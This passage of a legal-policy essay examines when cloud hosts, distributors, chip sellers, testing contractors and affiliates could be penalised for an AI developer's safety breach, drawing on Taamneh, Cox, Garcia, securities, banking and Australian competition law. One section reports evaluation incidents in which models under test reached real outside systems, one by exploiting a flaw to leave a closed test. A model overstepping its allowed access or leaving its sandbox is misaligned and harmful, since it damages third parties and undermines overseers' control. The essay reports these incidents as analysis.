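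A law must also specify which facts a partner must know to be liable. The hypothetical developer broke the law by releasing a model that it had promised, in its safety plan, to hold back. An engineer who had read the finding without reading the plan would know that the model was dangerous but not that releasing it broke the law. That ignorance is a weak excuse here because the developer had published the plan. It would be a better excuse if the breach were a missed audit or a late report to the state, which a host would have no reason to notice.

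### What the partner did

Most legal tests require "substantial" help and exclude ordinary service, meaning what a company sells to anyone on the same terms. A hosting company that rents servers to the developer at the list price is providing ordinary service. It goes beyond ordinary service if it lends the developer engineers to adapt the model to the host's chips, or advertises the model in its catalogue.

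Courts have mostly asked how closely the help was connected to the wrong and whether the helper treated the wrongdoer differently from its other customers. A test based on whether the breach could have happened without the partner would be too broad. No developer can release a model without computing power, so the test would make every host liable, along with the electricity company and the landlord.

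### Statutes that penalize helpers

Section 20(e) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC pursue anyone who "knowingly or recklessly provides substantial assistance" to a person breaking securities rules, and treats the helper as a violator "to the same extent" as the person it helped. Congress wrote the section in 1995, after the Supreme Court decided in *Central Bank of Denver* (1994) that defrauded investors could not sue those who had merely aided a fraud, because the statute did not mention aiding. Congress gave the SEC an express power to pursue aiders but did not give one to investors, and in 2010 it added the words "or recklessly". It was therefore more willing to help regulators than victims in cases against helpers, the opposite of its approach to controllers.

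*SEC v. Apuzzo* (2012) applied the section to Joseph Apuzzo, the finance chief of Terex, a construction equipment maker. The SEC accused him of helping a customer, United Rentals, report profits too early by signing agreements that hid part of the deal and approving inflated invoices. The trial judge dismissed the case because Apuzzo's help had not directly caused the harm. The appeals court in New York reinstated it, reasoning that the government, unlike a victim seeking compensation, does not have to prove direct causation when it enforces the law. The court added that strong evidence of knowledge reduces the amount of help that the SEC must prove.

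Banking law extends penalties beyond the bank to "institution-affiliated parties". These include the bank's directors, employees and controlling shareholders, as well as consultants and joint-venture partners who take part in running its affairs. An "independent contractor (including any attorney, appraiser, or accountant)" counts if it "knowingly or recklessly participates" in a violation of law, a breach of fiduciary duty or an unsafe practice. The contractor's conduct must also have caused, or been likely to cause, more than a minimal loss to the bank or a significant adverse effect on it. Regulators can fine these parties up to $1 million a day in the worst cases, before adjustment for inflation.

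Regulators tried to use that definition against a bank's auditor and failed. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined the accounting firm Grant Thornton $300,000 for a reckless audit of the First National Bank of Keystone, a West Virginia bank that collapsed in 1999. A federal appeals court cancelled the penalty in 2008. Although the firm had audited the bank badly, the court found that it had not participated in the bank's own unsafe practices. An AI law that copied the banking definition would probably not cover a contractor that tested a model carelessly, unless it listed careless testing as a violation in itself.

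The EU has fined a company for helping cartels under general competition law, which has no special wording for helpers. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings and collected sales data for two cartels of plastics-additive makers, though it sold no additives itself. The European Commission fined it €174,000 for each cartel. The Court of Justice upheld the fines in 2015, rejecting the consultancy's argument that nobody in its position could have foreseen them. In EU cartel cases, a company is liable if it meant to contribute to the common plan and either knew what the others were doing or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk.

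In all of these examples the helper faced a penalty of its own rather than joint and several liability for the others' fines. AC-Treuhand paid €348,000 of the roughly €173 million in fines on the whole group, and nobody could have collected the producers' share from the consultancy. If California added the SEC's formula to its AI law, the cloud company could owe up to $1 million per violation, but any part of the developer's own fine that the developer could not pay would stay unpaid. To recover the shortfall, a legislature would have to make helpers jointly liable as well, and a host that played a minor role might then owe the whole sum.

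### What courts have demanded in damages cases

The three American cases lawyers are most likely to cite on this subject are all private suits for damages. No regulator sought a penalty in any of them, so none would bind a legislature that wrote its own rule. They still matter because judges tend to give a phrase such as "aids and abets" its traditional meaning unless a statute defines it differently.

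In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a lawsuit over an attack in which a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a law that lets victims recover from anyone who aids an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family said the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, that their algorithms recommended its posts, and that they removed too few of them.

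The justices unanimously rejected the claim. They accepted that the companies knew they played some role in the group's activities, but held that the companies had not knowingly and substantially helped with this attack. A plaintiff who can show little knowledge must show more help, and vice versa. The companies had given the group the same service that billions of other people received, and the family had not alleged that the gunman ever used the platforms. The family was essentially complaining that the companies had failed to act, and courts have long been reluctant to treat inaction as assistance.

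Justice Thomas's opinion left open that a company might be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or if it sold a terrorist group "such dangerous wares" that the sale itself amounted to help. His example was a drug distributor that had mailed an illegal operation far more morphine than anyone would normally order. A model that can break into networks unaided looks more like the morphine than like a telephone line, but the servers it runs on are harder to classify.

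The family identified no duty to cut off customers who misuse a service. Thomas noted that when legislatures wanted to impose duties to remove content, they did so by statute, and that breaking such a duty would not have turned the companies' "distant inaction" into aiding this attack. A lawmaker who wants a cloud host to stop serving a dangerous model would therefore do better to require it to stop, with a penalty for failing to do so, than to hope that a court will treat continued service as assistance. Justice Jackson joined the opinion but stressed that it rested on particular allegations and that its common-law principles might not carry over to other settings.

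The defendant in *Cox* had more specific knowledge. Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices in roughly two years identifying accounts used to copy music illegally. Its policy allowed it to cut off a subscriber after 13 notices. Sony and other music companies pointed out that it had done so only 32 times in that period, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands of people who had not paid their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the copying identified in the notices. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

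In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (March 2026), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that Cox was not liable for its customers' copyright infringement. The majority held that a service provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service with no other significant use, but not merely by showing that it continued to serve known infringers. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) notes that the seven-justice majority seems to have rejected the "knowledge plus material contribution" test, which appeals courts had applied for more than fifty years. Two weeks later the Court also threw out a $46.7 million verdict against a Texas internet provider, according to JD Supra's *ISPs Off the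 Hook*.

Under the *Cox* test, almost no AI partner would be liable, because cloud hosting has many lawful uses and hosts seldom encourage developers to break safety rules. But the majority relied on the fact that the Copyright Act does not mention liability for other people's infringements, and on the general principle that Congress says so when it wants such liability. An AI statute that named only the developer, as California's does, would be open to the same objection, but one that expressly penalized knowing helpers would not.

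The closest of the three cases to the hypothetical one involved an AI developer and its cloud supplier. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to the chatbots on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. The founders had earlier built a language model at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing safety and fairness concerns. They left and started Character Technologies. In 2023, Google's cloud business began supplying the startup with specialised processors in return for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's technology and rehired the founders.

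In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims against Google proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). The court required actual knowledge for aiding and abetting, not just recklessness, but a plaintiff may prove knowledge by circumstantial evidence. Google's own staff had researched the dangers of the earlier model, and Garcia alleged that the startup had built its product on that model. If so, a jury could infer that Google knew the product was defective. The judge also distinguished *Taamneh* because Google offered the services at issue only to sophisticated customers and had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs, whereas ISIS had used Twitter like everyone else.

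The inference about knowledge is debatable. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary on the ruling on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the judge could not yet consider what Google or the startup had done to fix the problem after 2021, and that such evidence could have changed the result later. At that stage of a case, judges must accept the plaintiff's allegations as true. Google told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that the two companies were entirely separate and that it had not designed or managed any part of the app.

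In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle *Garcia*, and the judge dismissed the suit without deciding who was right, leaving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement also covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, as AFP reported in *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). *Garcia* therefore shows that a claim against an AI developer's cloud supplier can survive an early challenge, but not that such a claim can win.

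Garcia also brought a claim against Google that did not require proof of knowledge. Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable for harm from the finished product if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective. The judge allowed this claim to proceed too. A company can therefore face liability on one claim even if the plaintiff cannot prove the knowledge that another claim requires.

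### Four rules of proof

A legislature drafting a penalty for partners could choose among four rules.

- The regulator proves knowledge. This is the approach of the securities and banking statutes, which also accept recklessness.
- The law presumes knowledge from the partner's position, and the partner may disprove it. The position could be a seat on the developer's board, the right to attend its meetings as an observer, receipt of its safety reports, or simply hosting the model.
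- The partner must show that it made reasonable checks. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 works this way. A company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent this.
- The partner is liable without knowledge. The US Treasury can fine a company for dealing with a person under sanctions even if the company had no idea who the person was. The UK's Online Safety Act, which does not require knowledge either, at least protects sister companies that did not contribute to the breach.

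The main argument for presuming knowledge is that the partner holds the evidence. Only the cloud company knows which of its engineers opened the finding and what they told their managers. The argument is stronger for private plaintiffs such as Garcia, who must make their allegations before they can see the defendant's files, than for a regulator with power to demand documents. Such a regulator would mainly struggle to learn what people said but never wrote down.

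A presumption of knowledge also has to rest on a fact that usually goes with knowledge. Companies normally send board papers to both directors and observers, so it is fair to assume that either has seen a safety finding that went to the board. The presumption is fairer still for a company that received the report itself. Hosting does not usually go with knowledge, because a company may rent servers to thousands of customers and has no reason to read the safety reports of any one of them.

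The best objection to any test based on knowledge is that partners will avoid gaining that knowledge, as American banks had reason to do after *Fleet Factors*. Investors might give up their observer seats, and hosts might delete the contract clause that entitles them to test reports. Developers would then lose some of the few outsiders in a position to object to a release.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of rule affects this incentive. A developer has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year. The fine is $30 million, of which the developer can pay $3 million and a liable host owes the other $27 million. Reviewing the developer's safety reports would cost the host $200,000 a year and would reveal one breach in three. A host that discovers a breach drops the developer in time to avoid the fine, but loses $5 million in profit. The regulator detects every breach, and where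 the law presumes knowledge, the host disproves it one time in ten. The table gives the host's expected cost per year.

| Rule | Host that does not review | Host that reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator proves knowledge | $0 | $233,000 |
| Knowledge presumed from hosting | $486,000 | $557,000 |
| Host must show reasonable checks | $540,000 | $233,000 |
| Liability without knowledge | $540,000 | $593,000 |

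The host reviews the reports only if a review counts as a defence. If the regulator has to prove knowledge, a host that doesn't look pays nothing. Under a presumption of knowledge or strict liability, the review lowers the host's risk by too little to cover its cost. The ranking of the rules depends on how good the review is. A review that revealed every breach would cost the host $300,000 in total, and the host would also choose it under strict liability and the presumption. The presumption would also work better if the records of an honest review helped the host show that it had not known. A host that could disprove knowledge half the time with those records would expect to pay $413,000, less than the cost of not looking.

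For these reasons, a defence for partners that monitor and report seems the best reply to the objection about avoidance. American banks already have a similar arrangement, since the law requires them to report suspicious transactions and protects them from lawsuits by the customers they report. The weakness is that firms begin to report in order to protect themselves. In the 2023 fiscal year, banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million such reports, far more than investigators could study closely. There are far fewer AI developers than bank customers, so an AI regulator would receive fewer reports, but it would need staff who could tell real warnings from precautionary ones.

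A reporting defence also has no value to partners who would not otherwise be liable. Congress gave internet providers a defence against copyright claims, known as a safe harbour, if they had a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Sony argued in *Cox* that this defence would be pointless if providers were not liable for serving known infringers, but the majority answered that the statute creates defences and does not impose liability. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but worried that the majority's rule would leave providers with little reason to police their subscribers, according to Haug Partners' *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy*. A legislature that gave AI partners a reporting defence without making them liable for anything would repeat this mistake.

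### A cloud host that cannot see the work

A host knows who pays the bill, how many processors the customer uses and for how long. It can often guess from this that the customer is training a large model. It usually can't tell whether the customer has tested the model or kept the promises in its safety plan, and many customers would leave if the host could read their files. It would be unfair to presume that such a host knew of a breach, and the host could not comply with a requirement to check for breaches.

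Several proposals therefore limit hosts' duties to what they can see. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement a year later. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to ask whether certain customers meant to train a model that the bill covered. Either scheme would penalize a host for failing to ask or report, whatever the customer had done. These duties cost little to meet, but a customer can lie or split its work among several hosts so that none of them sees a large training run.

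The host in the hypothetical case is in a worse position because its engineers had read the finding. A regulator would have little difficulty proving knowledge under any of the four rules. It would be harder to show that putting the model online was substantial help. The host would cite *Taamneh* and argue that it serves every developer's models in the same way. The regulator would answer that the host made the forbidden release available to the public and owned 10% of the developer. Under the SEC's formula, the regulator should win.

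### A distributor selling the model

A distributor helps directly, because it gives customers the model that the developer should have held back. The remaining question is whether it knew about the breach. A requirement to make reasonable checks suits a distributor better than a host, because much of the relevant information is public. Before listing a new model, a distributor could compare a large developer's published safety framework with its report on that model. It could stop selling the model if the developer refused to answer questions about the differences.

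Such checks would not have caught the hypothetical breach. The contractor's finding was private, and a distributor that read the published documents would have seen only a promise to hold back dangerous models. It should not owe a fine for the period before the finding became public. Once the regulator or the press revealed the finding, the distributor would have actual knowledge, and each further sale would be a new decision to assist the breach. Holding a partner liable from the time it learns of the breach is easier to defend than holding it liable for the entire breach.

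### A chip seller

The company that sold the processors is further from the breach. It may have delivered them years earlier to a data centre that serves hundreds of customers, and after the sale it cannot monitor them or take them back. Under *Cox*, a general-purpose chip is the clearest example of a product with other significant uses. Shifting the burden of proof to the seller would achieve nothing, because no check at the time of sale could have revealed a breach that had not happened yet.

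Chip sellers face penalties over who buys their chips, under export rules that define knowledge broadly. Knowledge includes awareness that a fact is highly probable, which officials can infer from a seller's "willful avoidance of facts". Liability without any knowledge is also tolerable here when the check is simple, such as looking up a buyer on a government list of banned companies. That lookup is quicker and much more reliable than the review in the invented example, where strict liability failed because the review missed two breaches in three. But neither kind of rule makes the chip seller answer for how a lawful buyer tests its models.

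### A testing contractor

In the hypothetical case the contractor did its job by reporting the danger. It knew more than any other partner, so a presumption of knowledge would be correct, but it did nothing to help with the release. Its silence afterwards would matter only if the law required it to speak, as the FRONTIER Act would in the most dangerous cases. A contractor that softened its report to keep its client would be in a different position, because the developer could use the report to justify the release.

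Contractors faced a different problem in the summer of 2026, when the tests themselves caused harm. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security evaluations run with Irregular, a specialist testing company. The models had instructions to attack simulated targets in an environment Anthropic believed was sealed, but a configuration error had left it open to the internet. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic discovered this by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and said it had no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to escape.

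OpenAI then reported a similar case from a test that also involved Irregular, in which a model attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target. The next day Meta said that one of its models had broken into an outside company's service, and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed and involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", and that it was writing a paper on how to run such tests safely. These accounts come from *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026), written while Meta and Irregular were still investigating. Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing* reports that Irregular also told Reuters there were "no current open issues".

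A separate OpenAI incident is different because neither report attributes it to a contractor's configuration error. The models exploited an unknown software flaw to leave a closed test and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Suppose that letting a model under test reach strangers' computers were a safety breach by the developer. If the regulator had to prove knowledge, Irregular would almost certainly owe no penalty for the first incident, because companies do not knowingly leave a test open to the internet. It could be penalised only if it had kept the same setup after learning of the fault, and there is no suggestion in either report that it did. If the law presumed that Irregular knew of the fault because of its position, the company could probably rebut the presumption, since it would have had strong reason to fix a fault it knew about.

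A requirement to show reasonable checks rightly focuses on whether anyone confirmed that the environment was sealed before the tests began. Irregular's account does not show whether anyone did, and the developers would have to answer the same question. Anthropic found its incidents in its own records, so it could presumably have looked sooner. A rule that moved the whole fine to the contractor would encourage developers to hand their riskiest tests to small outside firms and blame those firms afterwards.

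A contractor's prompt report should also count in its favour. Irregular told Meta about the breach, and a reporting defence would reward that. Holding a tester liable regardless of what it knew would give it less reason to tell its client about a breach. A separate duty to secure test environments, with a fine scaled to the contractor's own revenue and a discount for reporting, would still give contractors a reason to check them without making a small firm liable for a large developer's penalty.

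## Benefit: whether profiting from a breach is enough

A regulator that cannot prove control or knowledge might instead ask who profited from the breach. In the hypothetical case, the sister company profited by selling its office assistant early, though it did not know of the contractor's finding.

Lawmakers and judges use benefit to decide how large a fine should be, to recover money from people who did nothing wrong, and to punish people for having gained. Each use needs its own justification. Deterrence justifies basing the size of a fine on benefit, since a $10 million fine will not stop a company that expects to make $50 million by breaking the rule. Recovery is justified because the holder has no good claim to the money. Someone who receives a stolen painting as a gift has to return it even if she did not know it was stolen, but she owes nothing more. Punishment takes more than the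 gain and expresses blame, so it must be based on something the person did or failed to do, and receiving money is weak evidence of either.

### How Australian law counts a group's gains

Australian competition law uses benefit to set the size of a penalty. Under section 76 of the Australian Parliament's *Competition and Consumer Act 2010*, a court can penalise a company that breaks the competition rules, along with anyone who aided or induced the breach or was "knowingly concerned in" it. A related company that merely profited owes nothing, but its profits can raise the maximum penalty for the company at fault. For most serious breaches, that maximum is the greatest of:

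- A$100 million (about US$70 million);
- three times the benefit that the company and its related companies obtained from the breach, if the court can determine it;
- 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the period of the breach, if the court cannot.

The first figure was A$50 million until 28 March 2026, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *New $100 million maximum penalty for competition and consumer law contraventions* (2026). Since 2007, Parliament has required courts to include related companies' sales in turnover, except sales within the group and sales unconnected with Australia. The EU also uses group turnover to cap some fines, but Australian courts use it only when they cannot work out the gain from the breach.

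Suppose an AI law copied this rule, and the early release earned the hypothetical developer $5 million and its sister company $40 million. Three times the developer's own gain is $15 million, so the maximum penalty would be the fixed sum of about $70 million. Counting the sister company's gain as well raises the maximum to $135 million. This makes sense because the parent can choose which subsidiary records the profit, and could otherwise use that choice to lower the maximum. But the developer alone would owe the $135 million, and it has only $3 million. The parent would owe a penalty only if it was knowingly concerned in the breach, which it probably was, since its head of products ordered the release.

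In a 1990 case against the company CSR, Justice French said the object of these penalties was to put "a price on contravention that is sufficiently high to deter repetition". A penalty of three times the gain makes a breach unprofitable on average if the regulator catches more than one breach in three, but nobody knows the true rate. In 2002 Justice Finkelstein refused to calculate penalties from the chance of detection, calling any such estimate "little more than an arbitrary exercise". With a fixed multiple, the court doesn't have to estimate that chance, but it still has to work out the gain.

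The 30% rule gives companies a reason to help determine the benefit. If a group's Australian turnover during the breach was A$10 billion and the court cannot determine the benefit, the maximum penalty is A$3 billion. If the group's own records show a benefit of A$20 million, the maximum falls to A$100 million. This would help an AI regulator, because the group knows far more than the regulator about what an early release was worth.

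The ordinary rule counts affiliates' profits but not those of a partner outside the group, such as a cloud host, because it is not a related company. For cartels, however, the Australian courts count the benefits obtained by "one or more persons", which can include companies outside the group. American law is less settled. Judges can base a securities penalty on the defendant's "gross pecuniary gain", but in *SEC v. Husain* a federal appeals court declined to decide whether they may count everyone's gains, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Summary Judgment Burden for SEC Penalties* (2023).

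### Recovering money from the innocent

American regulators can sometimes recover money from a "relief defendant", someone they do not accuse of any wrongdoing. The usual example is a bank or trustee holding a fraudster's money. The regulator must show that the relief defendant received ill-gotten funds and has no legitimate claim to them. Courts have ordered people to return gifts on this basis, because otherwise a fraudster could protect the proceeds by giving them to friends and relatives. Someone who gave something of value in exchange for the money, in good faith, can keep it.

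In *FTC v. LeadClick Media, LLC* (2016), the Second Circuit applied this test to a parent company. LeadClick ran a network of marketers who advertised weight-loss products on fake news sites. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the U.S. consumer-protection agency, sued LeadClick for deception and asked for $4.1 million that LeadClick had transferred to its parent, CoreLogic. The trial judge ordered CoreLogic to give up the money as part of an $11.9 million judgment, according to the FTC's announcement.

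The appeals court reversed the order against CoreLogic. CoreLogic, the parent company, had been paying LeadClick's bills under a shared accounting system, and both companies expected LeadClick to pay it back. The $4.1 million therefore repaid a loan, even though nobody had signed a loan agreement or charged interest.

AI developers often depend on their parent companies' money too. The hypothetical parent sends the developer money each month for wages. If both companies meant this as a loan, the parent could take the proceeds of the early release as repayment and probably keep them. If the parent had invested the money instead and received the proceeds as a dividend, whether it could keep them is less clear, because a shareholder gives nothing new in return for a dividend. The same question arises when a penalised water company pays dividends to its owners.

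Partners have an even simpler defence, which is that the money was payment for services. In *SEC v. Berkeley Healthcare Dynamics, LLC* (2022), the Ninth Circuit repeated that a court cannot recover money that a relief defendant received as "compensation in return for services rendered". That limit comes from its earlier decision in *SEC v. Ross*, in which a court-appointed receiver sought $21 million in commissions from agents who had sold unregistered securities. A cloud host's fees and a distributor's commission would normally qualify as payment for services, so a regulator seeking them would have to prove that the host or distributor had itself broken the law.

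The regulator also can't easily get around this by making the wrongdoer repay what its affiliates gained. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court found that such repayment conflicts with the general rule that each defendant is liable only for its own gains, with an exception for partners in "concerted wrongdoing". Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Supreme Court Limits Disgorgement in SEC Enforcement Actions* concludes that *Liu* casts doubt on an earlier case in which a defendant had to repay profits that only his associates had enjoyed.

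*Liu* also limited recovery to net profits and generally required the SEC to return the money to victims. The Supreme Court made recovery easier in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), holding that the SEC need not prove that the victims lost money. But a victim is still someone whose legal rights the defendant violated, and a skipped safety test may have no such victim. The justices left open whether the SEC can keep the money when it cannot practicably pay it to investors. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty, so a legislature that wants to recover gains from safety breaches should expressly allow the state to keep them.

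### A release three months early

Suppose a larger developer skips a legally required three-month test and releases its model three months early, earning an extra $400 million in revenue. A cloud partner hosts the model, takes 20% of the revenue and owns 20% of the developer's shares. The partner did not know that the developer had skipped the test.

The partner's direct share of the extra revenue is $80 million. If it spent $50 million on computing to serve the extra customers, its profit was $30 million. These figures assume that the $400 million was new revenue. If the model would have stayed on sale for just as long after a later release, much of the money would have arrived anyway, three months later.

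The justices in *Sripetch* described a 1936 case in which attribution was much easier. A Kentucky man charged tourists to see a cave, about a third of which lay under his neighbour's land, and the court gave the neighbour a third of the profits. No similar measurement exists for the partner's shares. If the developer's value rose from $50 billion to $56 billion over the three months, the partner's stake would have gained $1.2 billion, fifteen times its share of the extra revenue. Some of that gain might come from the early release, but some might come from new staff, a rival's failure or a general rise in the price of AI companies.

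Akey and Appel could measure how share prices reacted to *Bestfoods* because they had a known date, daily prices and similar companies for comparison. Many AI developers are private, so their shares are priced only when they raise money or someone sells. The partner may also not have sold its shares, and the gain could disappear when the public learns of the breach. Taking money from the developer would also reduce the value of the partner's stake. If a regulator recovered $100 million of profit from the developer, a partner with a 20% stake would bear $20 million of the loss, so charging the partner separately for that gain would take the same money twice.

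The partner's own profit is easier to deal with. The table shows what three different orders would cost the partner.

| Order against the partner | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery order, if the revenue share paid for hosting | $0 | The partner has a legitimate claim to the money |
| Recovery order, if the partner has no legitimate claim | $30 million | The order removes net profit only |
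| Penalty of three times the profit | $90 million | The partner broke a duty of its own or knowingly took part |

A recovery order returns the partner to where it would have been if the developer had run the test, so it does little to deter. If the regulator discovers half of such breaches, a partner facing only recovery orders still makes $15 million on average. If the regulator instead imposed a $90 million penalty for each breach it discovered, the partner would lose $15 million on average.

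But a penalty improves safety only if the partner could have affected the test. Defendants facing penalties also get more procedural protection. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant has a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks penalties for fraud. Justice Thomas argued in *Sripetch* that defendants should have the same right when the SEC seeks to recover their gains, but no other justice joined his opinion.

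### Who would a presumption of benefit catch?

A legislature might try to avoid these calculations by presuming that every company with a financial tie to the developer benefited from the breach. The presumption would usually be correct. The early release increased the electricity company's sales and the payment processor's fees. It gave customers three more months with a model they were willing to pay for, and it may have earned the developer's staff a bonus. Pension funds that own shares in the cloud partner gained a little, and the state collected more tax.

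Unlike sole ownership in *Akzo Nobel*, benefit seldom accompanies control or fault, so presuming that a company benefited does not help the regulator show that it deserves a penalty. Partners would also struggle to rebut the presumption. To prove that it gained nothing, a partner would have to show what it would have earned if the developer had run the test, which it cannot establish from its own files.

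A narrower rule could count only gains that the breach caused. This would exclude a landlord who receives fixed rent and a chip maker that sold its processors years earlier, but it would still include the electricity company and the customers. It would also exclude a parent company that ordered an early release and then lost money because the model sold badly, even though that parent is more to blame than any of the suppliers.

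A rule limited to gains above a normal return would exempt most suppliers. If the normal price for hosting the extra customers, including an ordinary profit, was $60 million, the regulator could claim $20 million of the partner's $80 million and leave it the rest. The normal price is hard to establish because deals that combine computing, shares and a cut of revenue are negotiated individually, and a large cut may be fair payment for backing a developer that could have failed. The rule would also miss a host that had read the safety finding but charged its usual price.

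Of the three rules, the one requiring gain plus either control or knowledge is best for punishment. The Second Circuit used similar reasoning to hold LeadClick itself liable. LeadClick knew about the fake news sites, had the power to reject marketers who used them, and took part in the deception. One employee advised a marketer that it was "much more realistic" to claim a weight loss of 10 to 12 pounds in four weeks.

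| Company | Gain caused by the breach | Gain above a normal return | Gain plus control or knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity company, unaware | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Host that read the finding and charged its usual price | Liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Partner with 20% of revenue, unaware | Liable | Liable for the excess | Not liable |
| Sister company selling the office assistant, unaware | Liable | Depends on its profit | Not liable |
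| Investor with a veto that read the finding | Liable if the regulator can measure the gain | Depends on its return | Liable |
| Parent that ordered a release and lost money | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

In most of these cases, profit adds little to the grounds for a penalty that control or knowledge already provides. A host that read the finding and put the model online could owe a penalty for knowing assistance whether or not it made a profit, and the parent that lost money should owe one because it gave the order. Profit matters more for the investor, which did nothing to help with the release. It could have blocked the release, knew it was illegal and stood to profit from it, so it had a motive to stay silent. A legislature could reasonably make that combination punishable, despite the risk that investors would avoid reading safety findings.

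The sister company should not owe a penalty, but there is a case for taking its extra profit. The American rules on relief defendants would probably not allow this, because the sister company's money came from its own customers and not from the developer. A new law could allow it, and the justification would be stronger than for taking the profit of an unrelated customer or supplier, because the sister company's profits belong indirectly to the parent, whose head of products ordered the release.

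## Evasion: companies arranged, sold or moved to escape a penalty

A company that had no part in a breach may still end up owning all of the developer's assets. In the hypothetical case, the parent moves the model and staff to the sister company once an investigation begins, so that the $30 million fine falls on a developer with no assets left. Some rules against such moves depend on why the group restructured, while others depend only on whether the same business continues under a different name.

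### The clause in SB 1047

California's vetoed 2024 bill, *SB 1047*, would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities and impose joint and several liability on affiliated entities" under two conditions. The affiliates must have taken steps, in developing the group's structure, to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability", and the structure must, as a result of those steps, frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or an injunction.

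The bill capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model, and it penalized only violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that used $300 million of computing power could therefore have owed up to $30 million. If its parent had moved the developer's assets elsewhere after the investigation began, the court could have ordered the parent or the sister company to pay the full amount.

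The final text requires one of the two conditions to cause the other. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which analyzes an earlier version, lists the same conditions without this requirement. Under the final text, a parent that had set up the developer as a separate company years earlier, so that its researchers could own shares in it, would not have become liable merely because the developer later ran out of money.

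Courts were to apply the clause "to the maximum extent allowed by law", a phrase that could have weakened it. A parent company would have argued that the phrase kept the ordinary limits on piercing the corporate veil, and if a judge had agreed, the clause would have had little effect.

### How the clause differs from ordinary veil-piercing

Judges developed the ordinary tests for holding an owner liable for a company's debt, and the tests vary by state. In California, a creditor must show that the company and its owner have such unity of interest and ownership that they are not really separate, and that treating the debt as the company's alone would be inequitable. In Ohio, a creditor must show that the owner controlled the company so completely that it could not act independently, that the owner used that control to commit fraud or a similarly unlawful act, and that the creditor lost money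 as a result.

SB 1047 did not require the degree of control that veil-piercing does, so a parent could have been liable for a developer that kept its own accounts and ran its own affairs. It also covered any affiliate, whereas veil-piercing normally reaches a company's owners, and reaching a sister company requires a further legal theory that only some states accept. However, the clause required proof of a purpose to avoid liability, which California's ordinary veil-piercing test does not. A court applying that test can rely on facts such as mixed bank accounts or a company that never had enough capital for its business. A state attorney general would probably have used both the clause and veil-piercing.

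It is hard to say how often the ordinary tests would help an AI regulator. The chapter *Piercing the Corporate Veil* reports that courts commonly pierce the veil under statutes such as environmental and antitrust laws, less often in accident cases, and more often against individuals than against corporate shareholders. The last two findings contradict Easterbrook and Fischel's 1985 reading of the cases. If the chapter is right, a regulator enforcing a statute has a better chance of piercing the veil than other creditors do, but this advantage is smaller when the owner is a company.

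Some states have been making veil-piercing harder. Ohio's Senate has passed *S. B. No. 146*, which would write the state's veil-piercing test into statute. As introduced, the bill covered "damages or civil penalties" and required state agencies to meet the same test as other claimants.

No later AI law has kept the SB 1047 clause. An early version of the RAISE Act in the New York State Senate copied it almost word for word, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), the governor then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it entirely with California's newer law, and the compromise replaced much of the bill's text. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such clause, and neither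 do SB 53, the Illinois law or the EU AI Act.

### Economic continuity in the EU

Under the principle of economic continuity in EU competition law, when a business changes hands after a breach, the Commission or a national authority can sometimes fine the company that now runs it instead of the company that broke the law. The principle does not depend on the motive for the transfer.

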